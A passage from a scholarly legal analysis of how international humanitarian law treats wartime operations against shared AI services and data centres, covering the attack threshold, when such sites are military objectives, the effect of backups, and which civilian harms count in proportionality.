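Schmitt thinks it is a mistake to treat either all data or no data as an object. Excluding data exposes civilians to very serious harm. But including all of it would outlaw things that armies have long done, such as altering an enemy's media output for propaganda, and he calls it naive to expect states with cyber forces to accept that. CCDCOE records a possible answer, that long and unopposed practice has created a customary exception for propaganda. The ICRC focuses on essential civilian data, such as medical and social security records. Schmitt finds this approach the most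 appealing but objects to its logic, since a file does not become an object just because losing it hurts more people.

A model's weights don't fit neatly into these categories. The legal scholar Heather Harrison Dinniss distinguishes data a system needs to function from data that only holds information, and her argument for protection covers only the first kind. That includes weights, because the AI service cannot run without them, but not a patient's file, even though the file may be much harder to replace.

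For a state that regards data as an object, erasing a model's weights from every server in a region is an attack, even if the damage is slight because the provider can copy the weights from another region. Erasing the army's own adapted version, which exists nowhere else, would cause a permanent loss, but that version would probably be a military objective in its own right. UNIDIR warns that an attacker might then try to justify bombing part of a building to destroy the data inside. For a state that denies that data is an object, erasing either version is an attack only if the loss of the service is enough to qualify as one or if the planner should expect physical harm.

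Altering a model's weights is harder to classify than shutting the service down, because the service keeps running. If data counts as an object, a harmful alteration is damage. If it does not, the classification depends largely on how bad the answers become. France's test might cover a prescription checker that regularly approves dangerous doses, since it no longer does its job, but probably not a slight loss of accuracy. Under the restrictive reading, corrupting a model may count as an attack more easily than shutting it down. Doctors will find another way to check doses if they know the service is down, but they may act on faulty answers if they don't know about the fault, so a planner should expect injuries.

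### Sorting the methods

The table shows how both readings apply to the ways of disabling a shared AI service. It leaves aside the dispute over whether data counts as an object. A state that regards data as an object would treat erasing or altering the weights as an attack under either reading.

| Method | Restrictive reading | Expansive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing the data centre | Attack | Attack |
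| Blowing up a substation or severing a cable | Attack | Attack |
| Switching off the power remotely | Only if physical harm is likely | Attack |
| Erasing server software or weights | Only if physical harm is likely | Attack |
| Encrypting the servers to lock out the operators | Only if physical harm is likely | Attack |
| Flooding the interface with traffic | Only if physical harm is likely | Disputed |
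| Altering the weights | Only if physical harm is likely | Probably, if the service becomes useless |
| Taking over the army's account to block it | Only if physical harm is likely | Probably |
| Copying the weights | Not an attack | Not an attack |
| Provider cuts off a customer by its own choice | Not an attack | Not an attack |

"Physical harm" here includes deaths and injuries that the planner should foresee among people who depend on the service. A remote power cut can also count as an attack because of damage to equipment, for example if the planner expects the chips to overheat once the cooling stops.

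Supporters of the expansive reading could disagree about whether a flood of traffic is an attack. Costa Rica counts temporary and reversible disabling as an attack, so it would presumably include a flood that takes the service down. France probably would not if the service came back on its own as soon as the traffic stopped. France's comparison with jamming might also apply, although jamming a propaganda site is very different from blocking a service that emergency departments use.

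The same states would probably also classify blocking the army's account as an attack, because the army's system no longer does what the army set it up to do. The classification matters less than in other cases because the civilian tenants keep their service.

A provider that cuts off a customer is in a different position from a warring party that disables a service. When Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200 in 2025, it used no violence, was not at war with Israel and disabled only its own product. Even the broadest national definitions of attack concern operations against someone else's systems during an armed conflict. The effects on users can still be the same as those of a cyber operation, but the rules on attack would not protect a hospital whose supplier ended its contract overnight.

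If a warring government ordered a provider on its territory to cut off every customer in the enemy country, the order would be harder to classify. It would resemble an embargo, and Israel lists economic sanctions among the things that have never counted as attacks. A state that defines "attack" broadly could reply that the order disables the enemy's systems just as malware would. None of the positions that CCDCOE quotes deals with this case.

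### Limits below the threshold

Some rules apply even to operations that are not attacks. Israel accepts in its speech, as excerpted on the Cyber Policy Portal, that in any military operation parties cannot "blatantly disregard" harm to civilians and must respect medical units.

It is less certain that a party whose operation falls below the attack threshold must spare purely civilian services. Article 48 requires parties to direct their "operations", not only their attacks, against military objectives. Biggio and Kastelic at first apply this to all military operations, but in their second version of the grid case, the restrictive reading leaves only the duty of constant care and special protections. The Protocol's text does not resolve the difference. CCDCOE notes that not everyone accepts the reference to operations as customary law, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary describes military operations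 as those that involve violence. A state that combined these arguments could conclude that it may shut down an AI service that has no military users.

Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that the duty of constant care in Article 57 is definitely customary law and so binds states that are not party to the Protocol. He cites the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which said that no state appeared to contest it. Schmitt also thought it customary in 2019, but he called this an open question in a later chapter, which Lubin quotes.

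Lubin also reads the duty broadly, applying it to intelligence work and data collection as well as fighting, and to harm to privacy and dignity. A commander would breach it by failing to properly consider the danger to civilians and possible alternatives. On that view, a cyber unit that shut down a region's AI service without trying to find out who used it would be in breach. A unit that did find out, looked for a narrower method, found none and went ahead would probably have complied, because the duty, which Schmitt describes as "general and poorly defined", sets no clear limit on civilian harm.

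### Schmitt's two policies

Schmitt did not expect states to settle the law soon, so he proposed two commitments that they could adopt voluntarily. The commitments would apply when a state concludes, on its own reading of IHL, that the rules on attack do not cover an operation.

Schmitt's first proposal is that states promise, with no balancing test, not to conduct cyber operations against civilian infrastructure or data if they would interfere with essential civilian functions or services. He chose to protect functions rather than types of equipment so that states would not have to argue about each server or database. His examples include social services for poor, elderly and disabled people, schools, and the integrity of financial data.

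States would have to decide which functions are essential, and Schmitt admits this will be difficult. He suspects many states would want to keep the option of blocking the bank accounts of an enemy dictator's associates. Earlier writers, including the ICRC lawyer Cordula Droege, doubted that a similar idea for digital safe havens had much chance.

The first policy protects only civilian infrastructure, and Schmitt accepts the prevailing view that military use turns an object into a military objective, except for any clearly separate parts. If an army and hospitals use an AI service on the same servers, those servers would probably lose the policy's protection, even though the hospitals' functions are just as essential.

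The second policy would cover that case. A state would promise not to carry out an operation if the expected concrete harm to civilians was excessive compared with the concrete benefit for the conflict. The promise would also apply to operations against military objectives, and every negative effect on civilians would count, including inconvenience. An operation would need a justification if it stopped a bank's customers from withdrawing cash or left hospital staff working through the night to retype records. The US Department of Defense already takes a similar position in its Law of War Manual, which says that cyber operations should not cause civilians unnecessary inconvenience even when they are not attacks.

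The policy counts more civilian harm than the proportionality rule does, which seems odd because the operations it covers are usually less violent. Schmitt answers that it also counts more of the attacker's benefits, which need not be direct or military. An attacker could include a shift in the enemy's negotiating position, even one caused by effects on civilian morale.

This concession could undo much of the protection. An attacker might claim that the public's distress at losing an AI service would push their government towards peace, and so count that distress as a benefit. Schmitt rules out malicious or vindictive operations and speculative benefits, but the state conducting the operation would decide whether its own forecast was speculative. He kept the high threshold of "excessive" because he thought states would reject anything stricter. He also reports, from conversations with cyber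 operators, that some armed forces already follow parts of both policies as rules of engagement or accepted practice.

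## When a shared AI service is a lawful target

If disabling a shared AI service is an attack, the attacker may target only a military objective. Under Article 52(2), the target must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and disabling it must offer a definite military advantage. If either condition is not met, the attacker may not target the service, however few civilians would suffer.

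### What the service does for the army

A data centre contributes to military action if an army uses it to process intelligence, plan operations or run military AI. In their March analysis for Just Security, the lawyers Klonowska and Schmitt treat this as self-evident and call the threshold relatively low. They say a data centre would not meet it if, for example, it held personnel files for civilian government employees, such as park rangers, whose work has nothing to do with the armed forces.

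An AI service can easily meet the requirement that a target contribute to military action. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped US forces find and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Any servers that did that work were contributing to military action, wherever they were located. The case would be much weaker if an army used a model only to draft routine letters.

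The number of civilian users makes no difference at this stage. In *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 primer in Just Security, Schmitt gives the example of a power plant that supplies a command post but sends almost all its electricity to civilians. The plant still contributes effectively to military action. In the imagined region with 60 hospitals, one team of intelligence staff using the service is therefore enough for it to make such a contribution, and the hospitals enter the assessment only later.

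Schmitt also says the attacker must assess each object by itself. Military use of one data centre does not make another a target, and an industry or network cannot be a target as such. In *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan applies this rule to Ukraine's drone strikes on more than twenty warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied drone components, but he also described the strikes as "long-range sanctions". Khachatryan answers that targeting law applies to individual objects, not to companies as sanctions do. The warehouses have only their owner in common, unlike the parts of an air defence network, which share a military function.

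Attackers can easily make the same mistake with cloud companies. A company's work for the Pentagon does not turn all its buildings into military objectives. On 31 March, Iranian state media threatened Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies by name, according to Georgia Tech.

### Contracts, past training and spare chips

An object can also qualify by its "purpose", meaning its intended future use, so an attacker need not wait until an army has moved its software into a data centre. But Schmitt says the evidence must be reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object that way.

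Lawyers disagree about whether a military contract is enough to make a provider's facilities lawful targets. Klonowska and Schmitt say the test is whether the particular object serves the military, or certainly will, not whether there is a contract. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a large Pentagon cloud contract, but US rules require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on military premises unless an official authorises otherwise. The contract is therefore poor evidence that one of their buildings in Bahrain serves the military.

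Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, are more permissive in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough to indicate what the enemy intends. The two positions may differ little where the contract identifies the equipment. If an army has reserved a particular server hall from next month, an attacker has good grounds to expect military use there, which a company-wide agreement would not provide.

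Alcala and Nasu also suggest that privately owned servers could qualify because of their capabilities, for example if they have enough processing power for real-time battlefield simulations. They warn against presuming that any data centre is targetable, but this argument could cover almost every modern AI data centre, since the chips that run a consumer chatbot can often do military work too. Schmitt excludes "mere capacity for conversion to military use" as a basis for targeting. The supercomputer that Alcala and Nasu cite, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, would probably qualify by its present use, because it already runs simulations for the US nuclear weapons programme.

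According to Klonowska and Schmitt, a data centre is not a lawful target merely because it trained a language model that an army now runs elsewhere, since destroying the data centre would leave the army with its model. The data centre can become a lawful target if the army is updating the model there or plans to.

Backup sites are a harder case. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026), Casey Biggerstaff, also at the US Military Academy, cites US Navy guidance that civilian runways may become military objectives once the enemy's military runways are unusable, because its air force will probably move to them. Biggerstaff applies the same reasoning to Russia's remaining refineries as Ukraine destroys the others. By analogy, disabling an army's main cloud region could make its designated failover region a lawful target, even though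 civilian tenants use it too. The attacker would need evidence that the army had arranged failover to that site, since a customer cannot move its work to just any surviving data centre.

### Money for the war

The United States reads "military action" more broadly than most states, so that it covers contributions to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability. An export oil terminal might then be a lawful target because its earnings pay for the war. Schmitt rejects this view, as do most states and commentators, because by the same logic almost every productive business in a country at war would be a target.

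Biggerstaff defends a narrower version, in which an attacker would have to trace the money from the particular object to military operations. Each extra step makes the advantage less certain. He thinks this might be possible for some Russian oil ports, and quotes the head of Ukraine's security service as saying that oil accounts for around 90 percent of Russia's defence budget. A cloud company's taxes would be much harder to trace, because they are a small part of a state's income and pay for schools as well as the military.

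| What the attacker knows about a data centre | Effective contribution to military action? |
|---|---|
| An army runs targeting or intelligence software there | Yes |
| An army has reserved a hall there for next month | Yes, if the evidence is reliable |
| It is the army's designated backup site | Probably, once the main site fails |
| Its owner has a general defence contract | Not by itself |
| It trained a model that an army now runs elsewhere | No |
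| Its chips are powerful enough for military work | Disputed; Schmitt says no |
| Its owner pays a lot of tax | No, in the view of most states |

### Whether backups defeat the advantage

The second part of the test often follows from the first. If an army is using an AI service to choose targets, disabling the service will usually hinder the army. But an army with a copy of its software elsewhere may lose very little.

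Klonowska and Schmitt say that an attack on one data centre still offers a definite but limited advantage when the data survives at others. That limit matters for proportionality. UNIDIR's commentary goes further, stating that the assessment of advantage "must be independent of the existence of redundancy measures". Alcala and Nasu, by contrast, say that destroying a server may not bring the required advantage if the same information is stored in several places, and that even very valuable computers may not qualify as lawful targets if the enemy has plenty of alternatives.

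UNIDIR gives no reason for its position, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty. Article 52 requires an advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", and a working backup is one of those circumstances. But if backups always defeated the advantage, an army could protect its targeting software from attack just by copying it. An attacker who planned to hit every copy could not lawfully hit the first. Biggerstaff points to a way around this, which is that the advantage may build up over several attacks if the attacker has reasonable grounds to expect it.

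Klonowska and Schmitt's position is the most workable of the three, except in extreme cases. If the army's work moves to another region within seconds and the attacker does not plan to strike again, it is hard to see a "definite" advantage. In the imagined region, the intelligence staff never copied their adapted model, so an attack that destroyed it would clearly satisfy this part of the test. A single strike might not if the attacker knew that the staff had an identical copy running abroad.

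### How sure the attacker must be

The rule on doubt is important for cloud services because outsiders can rarely see what a server is doing. Article 52(3) presumes civilian use for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, but an attacker could argue that a cloud region with military customers is not such an object. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual leaves less room for that argument, because commanders must presume that any object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

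Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*'s commentary on future use, the test is whether a reasonable attacker would find the reasonably available information reliable enough. Lawyers do not set a required percentage of certainty. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the answer depends on how valuable the target is, how likely the attack is to succeed, how uncertain the attacker is and how much harm a mistake would cause. They add that an attack launched with too little certainty is indiscriminate. A data centre that might run an army's targeting software and also serves hospitals is a valuable target, but a mistake would cause serious harm because the attacker would have hit the hospitals' systems for no military gain.

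In the imagined region, the published contract shows that the army is a tenant, but not which of the three buildings handles its work. Each building is a separate object, and two of them may be civilian, so the enemy cannot strike all three to be sure of hitting the right one. If the provider spreads every tenant's requests across the three sites, each might qualify as a lawful target, but the enemy would need evidence that the provider does this.

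The information also goes out of date. An object becomes civilian again when its military use ends, unless the attacker has good reason to expect that use to resume. An army with failover can move its work abroad much faster than it could empty a warehouse, so a building it used last week may now serve only banks and hospitals.

### Buildings, servers and data

If the attacker knows that the army uses a few racks in one building, the majority view, which the US Department of Defense shares, is that the entire building is a military objective. Schmitt holds a minority view that if the attacker can identify and hit only the part in military use, the rest of the building stays civilian and the attacker may not aim at it. Both sides agree that physically separate structures need separate assessments, and that civilians inside a targeted building keep their protection.

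The choice between the two views will seldom change whether a server hall is a lawful target for a missile strike. Klonowska and Schmitt doubt that a missile could damage one server without affecting the others, especially given the danger of fire. The choice could matter a lot for a cyber operation, because an attacker inside the provider's control software might be able to erase only the data on the army's racks. Under the majority view, taken literally, all the servers in the building are part of a lawful target, so only the rules on proportionality and precautions could protect the other tenants. Whether damage to civilian parts counts under those rules is disputed.

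Alcala and Nasu say a data centre is not a single object, so an attacker must separately examine the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. This seems to protect civilian tenants better than the majority view does. But they accept that the building may qualify as a lawful target because of what its servers do, so their approach might not protect a hospital's server from a bomb.

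Judging each component separately could help more in a cyber operation, where the attacker can choose between components. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026), law professors Moffett and Travers describe a "dual-use trap" in which the same data centres may host a country's hospital systems and its military targeting algorithms. Separate judgments would keep some hospital systems out of the trap, because a server that only stores patient records would remain civilian.

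A server that runs a shared AI model may have no separate civilian part, because it can serve a hospital and an army at once. An attacker who disables it cuts off both. The army's account and adapted model are easier to separate from civilian use, so an attacker required to judge each component would need to focus on those.

### How attackers have used the dual-use label

In their 2025 Yale Law Journal article *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*, Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue that armed forces now treat far too many civilian objects as targets. They think the United States has done much to spread the practice, so they compiled a dataset on US air strikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018. To build it, they compared the US military's press releases about strikes with official reports on civilian casualties and reporting from the ground. They discuss 14 types of object, including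 water plants, hospitals, banks, and media and telecoms sites, but data centres have no separate heading.

An attacker's description of a target may be unreliable. In March 2017, the US-led coalition bombed a building near Raqqa, Syria, that it said ISIS used exclusively. Human Rights Watch visited the site, found that it was a former school housing displaced families, and documented at least 40 civilian deaths. The coalition later admitted that number and described the building as a "militant multifunctional center".

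Hathaway and colleagues think the phrase "dual-use" itself appears to have done harm by casting suspicion on objects that civilians depend on. This would be hard to prove, because armed forces might have hit the same buildings under another name. They accept that many of these objects have long been lawful targets. Alcala and Nasu's research into state practice supports that point, finding that states have long treated refineries and some other civilian infrastructure as military objectives. This makes it harder to tell how much of the growth comes from a new idea.

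The article proposes that states collect better information about dual-use objects before they strike. It also proposes legal reforms on proportionality, war-sustaining objects, and indirect and cumulative harm to civilians. The proposal on information may be the most useful for cloud services, because an attacker often starts out knowing only that the enemy's army is a customer. It would not be easy to carry out, though, because providers keep their customers' identities secret, and for good reason.

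### Iran's reasons

Klonowska and Schmitt reject Iranian state television's explanation that the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres", because an attacker must establish a target's role before striking it. They think Iran more likely struck because US or other forces might have been using the sites.

The remaining question is how much Iran knew. The Guard's complaint about Amazon's support for the US military concerns the company as a whole rather than these data centres. Armies prefer computing close to the fighting, and US forces reportedly use Claude, which relies partly on Amazon. Both points suggest military use of the centres, but the American rules on data storage make it unlikely that the most sensitive work ran in the Gulf. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes broke the ban on attacking civilian objects if no army was using the centres or was almost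 certain to use them.

The strikes in Tehran are harder to assess. If the Revolutionary Guard used one of the data centres, as SMEX's sources suggest, the site could easily be a military objective. The case is weaker for Bank Sepah's salary records, even if some of the salaries were for soldiers, because late pay may hurt morale but a psychological gain is not a military advantage.

### Russia's and Ukraine's reasons

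The Russian Defence Ministry's September claim about "intelligence data" would be a good legal argument if it concerned a particular building. But it was about data centres in general, and Schmitt's rule requires attackers to assess each object. The December claim does identify a specific site, Ukrtelecom's in Kharkiv, though the ministry offered no proof. The "digital detox" joke suggests another aim, to take the internet away from the public, which is not a military advantage.

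Ukraine described its strikes on Yandex as retaliation and did not allege military use. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines Russia's and Ukraine's justifications for their strikes. In November, the pro-Russian site ANNA News reported on the article in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (Коледа, 2026). According to that report, Milanovic and Schmitt think Ukraine's strikes may conflict with international humanitarian law because Kyiv has not shown that the sites had a military use. The report's Russian headline presents this possible violation as definite, and its opening summary does not mention Russia's strikes.

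A lack of public proof does not settle whether Yandex was a lawful target. Article 52 does not require an attacker to publish its intelligence, and Biggerstaff warns that outside commentators seldom know what the attacker knew. But on 9 October Ukraine's General Staff explained the military role of the other targets it had hit, so it had good reason to do the same for Yandex if it had similar information.

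The available information about Yandex's customers does not help Ukraine's case much. In *Data centre warfare* (2026), researchers at the Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL), based at Aalto University in Finland and at Oxford, estimate that only about 5 percent of Russian public-sector internet domains depend directly on Yandex. A military unit could still rent servers there without having a public website, so the figure is only weak evidence against military use.

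The first Yandex strike, at Sasovo, may have a separate defence, because the data centre is inside a machine-tool factory under British sanctions. If the factory was making goods for the armed forces and the servers were in the same building, the majority view would make the whole building a lawful target. If the servers were in a separate building on the same site, Ukraine would need another reason to aim at them. The sanctions are not proof either way, because they depend on a company's links rather than on what happens in a particular hall.

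### Setting back a rival's AI industry

A government might hope that destroying supercomputers will slow the enemy's AI development. OBrien (2026), a strategist, predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that states will from now on regard data centres as effective and legitimate strategic targets. The legal test for a target is narrower, because Schmitt excludes advantages that are only economic, financial or political.

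An AI company's computers are like a factory that could make either cars or tanks. If a supercomputer is training a model the army ordered for choosing targets, it resembles an arms factory, and destroying it offers a military advantage. The US Department of Defense says the advantage need not be immediate, so a model due next year might be enough. If the supercomputer is training a shopping assistant, destroying it offers an economic advantage.

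General-purpose models fall between these cases, since an army might adopt any good one. Schmitt's discussion of Wildberries suggests how to treat them. Ordinary electronic parts that could go into drones remain civilian while they are stock for sale, and become a target once someone commits them to military production. In the same way, the hope that weakening Yandex will eventually weaken the Russian army does not justify a strike. Evidence that the army had arranged to use Yandex's next model might justify one, but only against the machines training that model.

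### Retaliation

Retaliation does not turn a civilian object into a military one. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Article 52(1) prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, and both Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres, even if unlawful, therefore cannot justify Ukraine's attacks on Yandex, and Ukraine's attacks cannot justify Russia's. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, Russia's Defence Ministry described strikes on infrastructure as a response to "terrorist attacks by Ukraine" and also said that Ukrainian forces used the sites. Of these two reasons, only the use of the sites by Ukrainian forces could make the strikes lawful.

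States outside the treaty may have slightly more freedom to carry out reprisals against civilian objects. The United States disputes that customary law bans such reprisals, and the ICRC has not asserted a complete ban. But Schmitt lists strict conditions. The state must first demand that the enemy stop, give warning, and exhaust other ways of making it comply. A very senior official must authorise the reprisal, which must be proportionate. Only the victim of the original violation may respond, and only against the state responsible.

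Iran could not meet the last condition in the Gulf, because even if US air strikes on Iran were unlawful, they would not permit a reprisal against objects in the Emirates or Bahrain. An otherwise lawful attack does not become unlawful because the attacker wants revenge. If an army was running its targeting software at Kaluga, Ukraine could strike the site for that reason, even if it called the strike retaliation.

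### Services hosted in neutral states

An army's AI service may run in a country that is not part of the war. The Microsoft servers that reportedly held phone calls the Israeli military had intercepted were in the Netherlands. According to DIESL, Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022. UNIDIR warns that a warring party may feel compelled to strike far from the fighting to cut off its enemy's cloud.

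The definition of a military objective has no exception for neutral territory, so a server in Amsterdam that stores intelligence for an army could satisfy both parts of it. That alone would not make an attack on the server lawful, because the UN Charter separately prohibits force against another state except in cases such as self-defence. An attack on a neutral state would also usually start a new war. Klonowska and Schmitt say that Iran did this when it bombarded targets in the Emirates and Bahrain that were not American bases.

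Moving a service abroad can therefore protect it in practice even where Article 52 does not. An army could take advantage of this by running its targeting software in a neutral country's cloud that the country's hospitals also use. If the enemy decided to accept a wider war, those hospitals would be exposed to attack in a conflict their government had tried to stay out of.

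## Which civilian harms are weighed

An attacker that has good grounds to treat a shared AI service as a military objective must next estimate the harm to civilians. Article 51(5)(b) lists loss of life, injury and damage to civilian objects, alone or in combination. This list suits bomb damage better than the failure of an AI service, where the first effect is that something stops working and most users lose only time or money. Lawyers disagree about how much of this the assessment should include. The answer can decide whether an attack is lawful, because only harm that the attacker must count can make the attack excessive.

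### The civilian part of the target

Suppose the enemy in the imagined region learns which of the three buildings runs the army's computing and bombs it, also destroying the hospitals' servers inside. Under the whole-object view, the attacker need not weigh the loss of those servers, because the whole building has become a military objective and the proportionality rule does not count damage to military objectives. Under the ICRC view, the building is also a military objective, but the attacker must still weigh the harm to its civilian parts and uses.

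Klonowska and Schmitt, writing in Just Security, attribute the whole-object view to the United States and Israel and describe the ICRC view as widely accepted. Schmitt set out the debate earlier in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (2021), a post on the Lieber Institute's Articles of War blog. He notes that Denmark's 2020 military manual also takes the whole-object view of indivisible objects, and that many other armed forces take a similar approach.

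Israel destroyed the Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza, a 12-storey building with apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel said that Hamas occupied several floors and that it could not bring down only those. It considered the whole tower a military objective, so it did not count damage to the civilian offices in the proportionality assessment.

Under the whole-object view, the attacker still has to count people in the building, damage to neighbouring buildings, and deaths elsewhere that result from the loss of the target. Israel also counts civilian belongings inside, such as furniture. A hospital's own server in a rented rack resembles furniture in some ways, but Klonowska and Schmitt think the servers in a data centre probably share the building's status. As a matter of policy, Israel and Denmark sometimes count more than the whole-object view requires. Danish forces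 count the civilian share of a target when it is of "particular and direct importance" to protected people, and a hall full of patient records would probably qualify.

The ICRC's main argument is that the whole-object view can produce terrible results. If a minor military use turns an entire object into a target, the attacker can ignore harm to the rest of it, however important it is. Schmitt accepts that this could permit attacks whose harm to civilians far outweighs the military need. But he thinks the treaty's wording rules out the ICRC's solution, because it defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective, so one building cannot be both. He also fears that the ICRC view encourages armies to move into large civilian buildings for protection.

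That incentive exists in cloud computing, where an army can share infrastructure with a hospital by opening an account. But the whole-object view puts the burden on the hospital, which usually cannot know who else uses that infrastructure.

The American position is not clear-cut. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its Law of War Manual, quotes a 2012 speech by Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser. Koh said that parties assessing proportionality must consider "the harm to the civilian uses" of shared infrastructure. The ICRC cites the same section of the manual in support of its own view. Schmitt thinks such citations misread the manuals, which he takes to mean harm outside the target. In his view, an attacker that disables a shared power station must count the patients who die without electricity, but not the lost electricity itself. Koh's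 words do not obviously fit that reading, since he spoke of civilian uses rather than deaths.

Under Schmitt's minority view, damage to the hospitals' servers would count only if the attacker could have hit the army's part separately. When he set out this view in 2021, he knew of no state that had adopted it. It would give little protection to hospitals whose work runs on the same chips as the army's.

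Commanders who leave the civilian parts of a shared service out of the proportionality assessment may also risk being found to have targeted civilians. In *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026), Mark Lattimer, head of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal was prepared to infer from some apparently disproportionate attacks that civilians were the real target. An attacker that never weighed the civilian damage will find it harder to rebut that inference.

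Some scholars would not apply proportionality weighing to certain strikes. Articles of War's *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of “Incidental” Civilian Harm* (2025) describes a thesis that civilian harm is "incidental" only if it is a mere side-consequence of an attack. On that reading, a strike on a model that serves 60 hospitals and one intelligence team might be indiscriminate before any weighing. Schmitt's example of a power plant that sends almost all its electricity to civilians instead assumes that the attacker may weigh the harm.

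### The Old Bridge of Mostar

In November 1993 a tank of the Croatian Defence Council (HVO), the Bosnian Croat army, shelled the Old Bridge in Mostar for a whole day and left it on the point of collapse. The mainly Muslim Bosnian army used the bridge to move troops and supplies, and residents of a Muslim enclave on the right bank depended on it for food and medicine. Tribess's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Prlić et al* collects the relevant passages from the Yugoslavia tribunal's two judgments.

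The Trial Chamber held in 2013 that the bridge was a military target but that the HVO's destruction of it was disproportionate. It relied on the enclave's almost total isolation, the lack of food and medical supplies, and a "very significant psychological impact" on Mostar's Muslims. It also noted that there were very few other supply routes and that the HVO destroyed another bridge a few days later, cutting off the last way across the river.

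The ICRC cites the judgment in support of its view. But the case does not help decide between the two views, because the army used the entire bridge and no part was purely civilian. In a 2021 Articles of War post, Schmitt treats it as a case about knock-on effects and thinks the Trial Chamber was right to count them. People cut off from food and medicine will foreseeably starve or fall ill, which is injury whatever the status of the bridge.

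Both views can therefore lead to the Trial Chamber's result, but they would differ if losing the bridge had meant only a long detour. A commander following the ICRC view would then have to weigh the lost crossing, though probably lightly, while one following the whole-object view would have nothing to weigh.

The Appeals Chamber overturned this part of the judgment in 2017 because of how the tribunal defined the crime, which was wanton destruction not justified by military necessity. The majority reasoned that destroying a military target offers a definite military advantage, and noted that the trial judges had not found that the attack destroyed any other property. It did not rule on whether the harm to residents was excessive.

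Judge Fausto Pocar dissented, arguing that a disproportionate attack is unlawful and so cannot count as necessary. He thought the majority appeared to uphold the finding of disproportionality. In the Chatham House paper *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gillard (2018) finds it unclear how far the trial judgment still serves as a precedent. Jean-Claude Antonetti, who presided at the trial, had rejected proportionality weighing altogether, writing that "there is no such thing as proportionate destruction". His position goes well beyond the whole-object view, which still requires an attacker to count starving residents.

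JusticeInfo's *Was the destruction of Old Mostar Bridge a war crime?* criticizes the trial judges for spending 80 paragraphs on the bridge without explaining how they weighed physical, psychological and cultural harm. This makes the case a limited guide for AI services. The reasoning on residents' isolation applies fairly well to a city whose hospitals, payments and water systems all depend on one cloud region, but the reasoning on psychological harm probably does not, because much of that harm came from what the bridge meant to the people of Mostar.

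### Loss of functionality as damage

Although a missile strike on a data centre is certainly an attack, lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must count computers elsewhere as damaged if they only lose functionality. Computers in a hospital across the city, for example, may be intact but useless because the program they run has lost its server.

The ICRC says that disabling a civilian system must count as incidental harm even without physical damage. It argues that, for consistency, any harm that civilian objects are protected from in a direct attack should also count when it is a side effect. If disabling a hospital's computers on purpose would be an attack on a civilian object, disabling them as a side effect of another attack is incidental harm. States such as France and Germany, which accept that disabling a system can be an attack, would find this hard to reject. Israel, which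 requires physical damage, could presumably use the same reasoning to exclude the loss of the computers.

Klonowska and Schmitt call the question unsettled. Schmitt was firmer about buildings in his 2021 post, where he said that loss of use is not damage, but that the attacker may consider what an object was for when judging the importance of physical damage to it. Gillard reasons similarly that displacement is not incidental harm in itself, but that an attacker should give homes more weight than business premises because destroying homes displaces people. By the same reasoning, a burnt server that held patient records should weigh more than one that ran a game.

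Under this approach, the hospital's loss counts only if the attack physically damages a civilian object. If the attacker takes the whole-object view, or shuts the service down without breaking anything, there is no such damage, so the lost function adds no weight. Whether erasing files counts as damage depends on the separate dispute over whether data is an object.

The US Department of Defense also lets attackers ignore "temporary losses", and gives a minor, brief disruption of internet services as an example, but it does not define "brief". The length of the outage for users seems a better measure of the loss than the time needed to repair the building. By that measure, Datagroup's clients, who reportedly kept their services, lost much less than Amazon's Gulf customers who had no copy elsewhere.

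### Inconvenience, lost income and hunger

Lawyers agree that mere inconvenience does not count as incidental harm. The US Law of War Manual also generally excludes economic losses from internet disruption, such as online sales lost by businesses in the country at war. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual*, an essay that criticises other parts of the manual, likewise excludes the income a family loses when a relative dies and the jobs lost when a factory is bombed.

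Under this standard, an attacker could leave most of the disruption users reported in 2026 out of the proportionality assessment. Missed taxi bookings, postponed court hearings and lost sales are not deaths or injuries, and they are damage only if that term includes lost functionality. The result can look arbitrary, since the attacker must weigh a cracked wall but not a year's lost income. A defender of the rule could answer that almost every attack costs civilians money, and that states would not accept a rule requiring commanders to estimate all of it.

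Economic disruption counts once it makes people hungry or ill. Klonowska and Schmitt use the example of Dubai residents who could not reach their bank accounts. An attacker need not consider that loss of access unless it would eventually have physical consequences, such as severe hunger. Gillard finds nothing in the treaty's drafting history to suggest that "injury" excludes disease. If it did, an attacker would have to count a nuclear weapon's blast wounds but not its radiation sickness.

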